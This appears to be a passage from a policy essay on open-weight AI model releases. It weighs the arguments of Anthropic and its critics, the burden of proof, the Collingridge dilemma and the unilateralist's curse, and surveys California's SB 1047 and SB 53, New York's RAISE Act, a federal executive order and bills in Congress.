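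Anthropic sells only closed models, faces price pressure from cheap open ones, and was preparing to go public. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, yet both signed the letter, so commercial interest does not fully predict which side a company took. But they signed only after their absence had become news, and signing required little of them, because the letter commits nobody to publishing a model. Employees don't always share their employer's view either. In the same week, Anthropic joined a petition in which more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

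In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of opposing a ban in name while wanting to forbid what makes open models good. He argues that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and that Anthropic is badly placed to complain about it after building a library of pirated books. He also warns that restrictions would leave the next generation of software built on non-American models, much as the internet came to run on Linux.

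The point about pirated books shows that Anthropic is inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether dangerous models need testing. Masnick's argument about distillation is stronger. Training a model on Claude's answers doesn't make it more dangerous, so a crackdown on distillation protects Anthropic's business directly and public safety only indirectly, by slowing rivals whom American law can't reach.

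### Facts that nobody has measured

Amodei and the signatories make opposite guesses about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, and tests of current models suggest that the answer differs between software and biology. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that one would also need to know who can get something similar elsewhere, because withholding a model delays only those who can't. A spy agency might steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, but the volunteers who maintain a small program often can't do any of these.

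For illustration, Commey assumes that skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. The chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by the average time. After a year, 39% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. At that point, publishing at the start would therefore make a difference to a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers.

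But casual criminals may have no substitute, so publishing would help nearly all of them. Someone who mainly fears petty fraud therefore has a reason not to publish, even though the same figures give someone who mainly fears intelligence agencies a reason to do so.

A head start for selected defenders protects them only if they finish deploying repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and attackers need 1.05 years, as before, then under Commey's assumptions a three-month head start would succeed about 35% of the time and a one-year head start about 64%.

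Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the range of values assumed. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about a release even if both reason correctly. Better measurements would settle some of these disputes. The first thing to measure is how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes.

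### The same facts, different priorities

Measurement would not settle all the disagreements about a remedy. Suppose everyone agrees that publishing a certain model would bring $500 million in benefits and add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so a person who counts every dollar equally would publish the model. Another person might count losses in a disaster ten times as heavily, because a society may not recover from them as it does from many small losses. For that person, the weighted expected harm is $1 billion, which exceeds the benefits, so the model should stay private. A third person may object to both calculations because they think no company should decide alone who gets such a powerful tool.

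*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that some models might enable serious misuse if they are open, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if they are closed. Recognizing both risks is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much misuse to accept in exchange for less concentration of power.

The July exchange shows the same difference. Both sides fear concentrated power, but in different hands. The signatories worry about a few companies controlling everyone's access, and they describe closed models as single points of failure. Amodei mainly fears an authoritarian government having more powerful AI than the United States. He says that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army. The two sides could therefore agree on every test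 result and still want different laws.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to rest on "demonstrated safety". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar demand for models that developers suspect could help create weapons of mass destruction. These models need thorough testing and an independent evaluation before release, and a standing promise to publish weights would get in the way.

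The same test result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model gives no useful help with any of the dangerous requests in a test. If opponents of release have to demonstrate harm, the developer can publish, because nobody has found any. If the developer has to demonstrate safety, it may have to keep testing, because the model could still have a dangerous failure rate.

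A strict demand for proof of safety would stop almost all releases, because nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. Waiting until people are harmed before restricting a model would be reckless if the harm might be a pandemic. It seems better to require stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm gets worse and harder to reverse.

The two sides may also be closer than their slogans make them sound. The signatories mention evaluation and red-teaming in the same sentence as "demonstrated harms", so they might count harms that testers demonstrate before release. That would put them fairly close to Amodei, who wants such questions to be settled by testing "rather than be decided in advance". They would still disagree about a developer that refuses to run the test.

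### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument about proof is difficult partly because the best evidence comes late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that arises with many inventions. Early on, a society could easily change a technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have built so much around it that changing the technology is slow and expensive.

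For open-weight models, much of this dilemma centers on the moment of publication. Until then, the developer can change or withhold the model, but has only test results to go on. By the time everyone can see what people do with the model, nobody can take it back. Zhang concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. The difficulty grows if people later find ways to make the same weights much more capable than they were when tested.

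Restrictions can also become hard to change. Suppose a government sets up a licensing office because of a danger that turns out to be minor. The companies that have paid for licences benefit from keeping newcomers out, and the office's staff have jobs to defend. People who fear early regulation and people who fear early release can therefore both cite Collingridge.

One response is to start with measures that produce information and are easy to reverse. Developers can report what they test and what goes wrong, and lawmakers can review the rules every year. This keeps the law flexible but does nothing about weights already published. For the few models whose release might do irreversible damage on a huge scale, a government that only collects reports will learn about a mistake too late to prevent the damage.

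### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far has concerned one developer, but many now train models of similar quality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this makes mistakes more likely even if everyone means well.

Suppose ten developers have each trained a similar model that would do more harm than good if published. Each judges the matter separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly and keep the model private is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. That chance would be 10% with one developer and 88% with twenty. In general, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N developers who each have a chance p of making the mistake.

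Nobody in this example is greedy or unusually careless. The trouble is that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, or each could correct for the curse on its own. A developer that finds itself alone in favour of publishing should take this as a sign that it may have overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, with four decision-makers, each should act only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in its own estimates. The group could also vote. If the ten developers published only when at least six were in favour, they would publish by mistake in about one in 6,800 cases instead of two in three.

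Something like this happened in 2019, when one student decided not to publish a copy of GPT-2 but a group at Brown University released a similar model. The release was probably harmless. The unilateralist's curse describes who ends up making the decision, which may still be the right one.

The model fits some releases badly:

- The developers' errors may not be independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will probably be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release stays near 10%.
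- Developers may not be acting for the common good. A company that publishes to take customers from a rival needs a different incentive, and more modesty about its own judgement won't supply one.
- Ten models are not one decision. Once somebody has published, a second release usually adds less harm than the first.
- Publishing may be the right choice. Then it is an advantage that any one of ten developers can do it, because a few overcautious ones can't deprive everybody.

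A system of vetoes creates the opposite problem. If a useful model needs the approval of ten agencies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will refuse about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They also accept that many admired people in history acted against the judgement of their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War.

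The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good reason to decide jointly whether to release a model that might help cause a pandemic, since a single publication could be enough to cause one. It is a weaker reason for joint decisions about models that might help with hacking, because several strong open-weight models are already available and many of the decisions are about whether to release another.

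### Rules that stop at the border

A national law can make all the developers in one country follow a common decision. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that without an international rule, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries as it does to developers, and the country most favourable to release decides for the rest.

American law can stop OpenAI from publishing a model, but it can't stop Moonshot from publishing one in Beijing. People who download models increasingly start with Chinese ones, so rules for American developers miss many of the models that most need covering. Supporters of open release conclude that such rules would mainly weaken American developers, while supporters of testing conclude that the rules have to be international.

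Amodei writes that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part for testing to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. That is plausible because a pandemic would threaten everyone, but cooperation against hacking is less plausible because governments use the same tools against each other.

Some testing can happen without a treaty. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, because the company was already selling access to the model as a hosted service. But they had no power to delay the release, and they could not test a model in advance if its developer published the weights on the day it launched.

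### California's two bills

American states were the first to try to turn these arguments into law. California's SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to prepare safety plans, pay for outside audits, and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the liability and the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers "directly control". Open-weight developers would therefore not have had to shut down other people's copies, which they cannot do.

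California's SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train, and modified versions on which somebody had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because of how it determined which models to cover. He argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system, without enough evidence about actual risks. The next bill left out liability, among other things, although his message had not mentioned it.

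Newsom was right that a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. But a regulator can find out how much computation a developer used before anyone tests the model, whereas measuring danger directly requires the disputed tests. A threshold based on computation is best used to decide which developers must test their models, since it is too rough a measure for deciding which models they may release.

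In September 2025 Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. It keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore leaves out the small, specialised models that Newsom had worried about. SB 53 also drops the audits, the shutdown duty and the liability for catastrophic harm that *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) lists among the vetoed bill's requirements. Large developers must instead publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which partly addresses Collingridge's concern.

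The concessions won over some opponents. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53 as more balanced. OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly.

SB 53 also has a marginal-risk test in its definitions. A model's answers don't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find substantially the same information in another public source, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The test protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but depending on how courts read "another source", it could also let each developer defend its model by pointing to those that others have already published.

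### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature began with a stronger bill than California's but ended with a similar law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions.

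| | California's SB 53 | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for training such models | The same developers as in California |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
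| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also mentions pressure from the technology industry.

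For people worried about open weights, the biggest loss was the removal of the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. New York's original bill defined "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to modify and copy, so the state could have treated an unreasonably dangerous open release as illegal. Under the amended law, a large developer has to describe the risks before it publishes a model but can then go ahead.

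The original definition of harm also had an unusually direct rule about downstream misuse. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and somebody could reasonably have prevented it. The rule combined foresight and control, much as the best philosophical accounts do. The amendments replaced that definition with California's, which has no such rule.

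New York's law kept some provisions that California's lacks. Large developers must register with a new state office and help pay for it, and the office can write further rules, so it could later require more than disclosure. Universities doing academic research are exempt. But the fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

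Some oppose even disclosure requirements. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Voluntary testing and the missing open models

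The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

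An earlier draft went further, allowing the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled that draft, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some officials had wanted compulsory testing, and that David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar" and still an adviser, secured the voluntary approach and the shorter period.

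The detailed framework followed in August, but the White House did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covered only closed models (*Inside Trump's AI framework*). They said it expressly left open models free of restrictions after release and did not clearly define what made a model "state-of-the-art".

From a safety standpoint, excluding open-weight developers is backwards, because they are the ones who can't correct a mistake after release. The exclusion does have practical reasons. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, their developers probably wouldn't volunteer, and testing only American models could put American developers at a disadvantage. But an American company that publishes a very capable open-weight model could take part. CAISI can still test open models, including Chinese ones, outside this framework.

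The government was still willing to use compulsion even though testing was voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Developers had been promised that there would be no licensing system, but they had no clear rule about when the government would step in. This is bad for both companies and the public, because a published standard would have let everyone see whether the decision was justified.

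### Congress after the November elections

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act avoids most of this argument. The bill would have the Commerce Department help Americans adopt American open models and publish assessments of the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The assessments would cover censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with biological and other weapons. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September.

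Evans's office mentions neither a ban on Chinese models nor compulsory testing of American ones. That makes the bill easier to support, but the bill would prevent little misuse by itself. The public assessments could help a bank choose a model, though they would be more useful if the department applied the same tests to American models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the bill a double standard for this reason. The bill also would not encourage the international testing Amodei thinks necessary.

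Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the more ambitious FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Their original bill would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. This would restore the kind of outside scrutiny that California and New York had dropped. In return, companies would get one national rulebook, because states could not impose new duties of their own on developers in those areas.

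It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither state has this power. It could stop a dangerous open release if used before publication, but could do little about the copies afterwards.

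In November, voters gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January, and the deal began to break down. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would keep stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Trahan's version is better for states that want to go further than Congress, but it removes much of what the industry would get from the deal.

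Trahan may still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the Democrats would be four short. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If everyone voted, that would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Some provisions lost with SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, may return in Congress. Wiener won a House seat in November and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. SB 1047 limited that duty to models under the developer's direct control. Without the same limit, Lieu's bill could make it illegal to publish the weights of any model it covers, because no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer.
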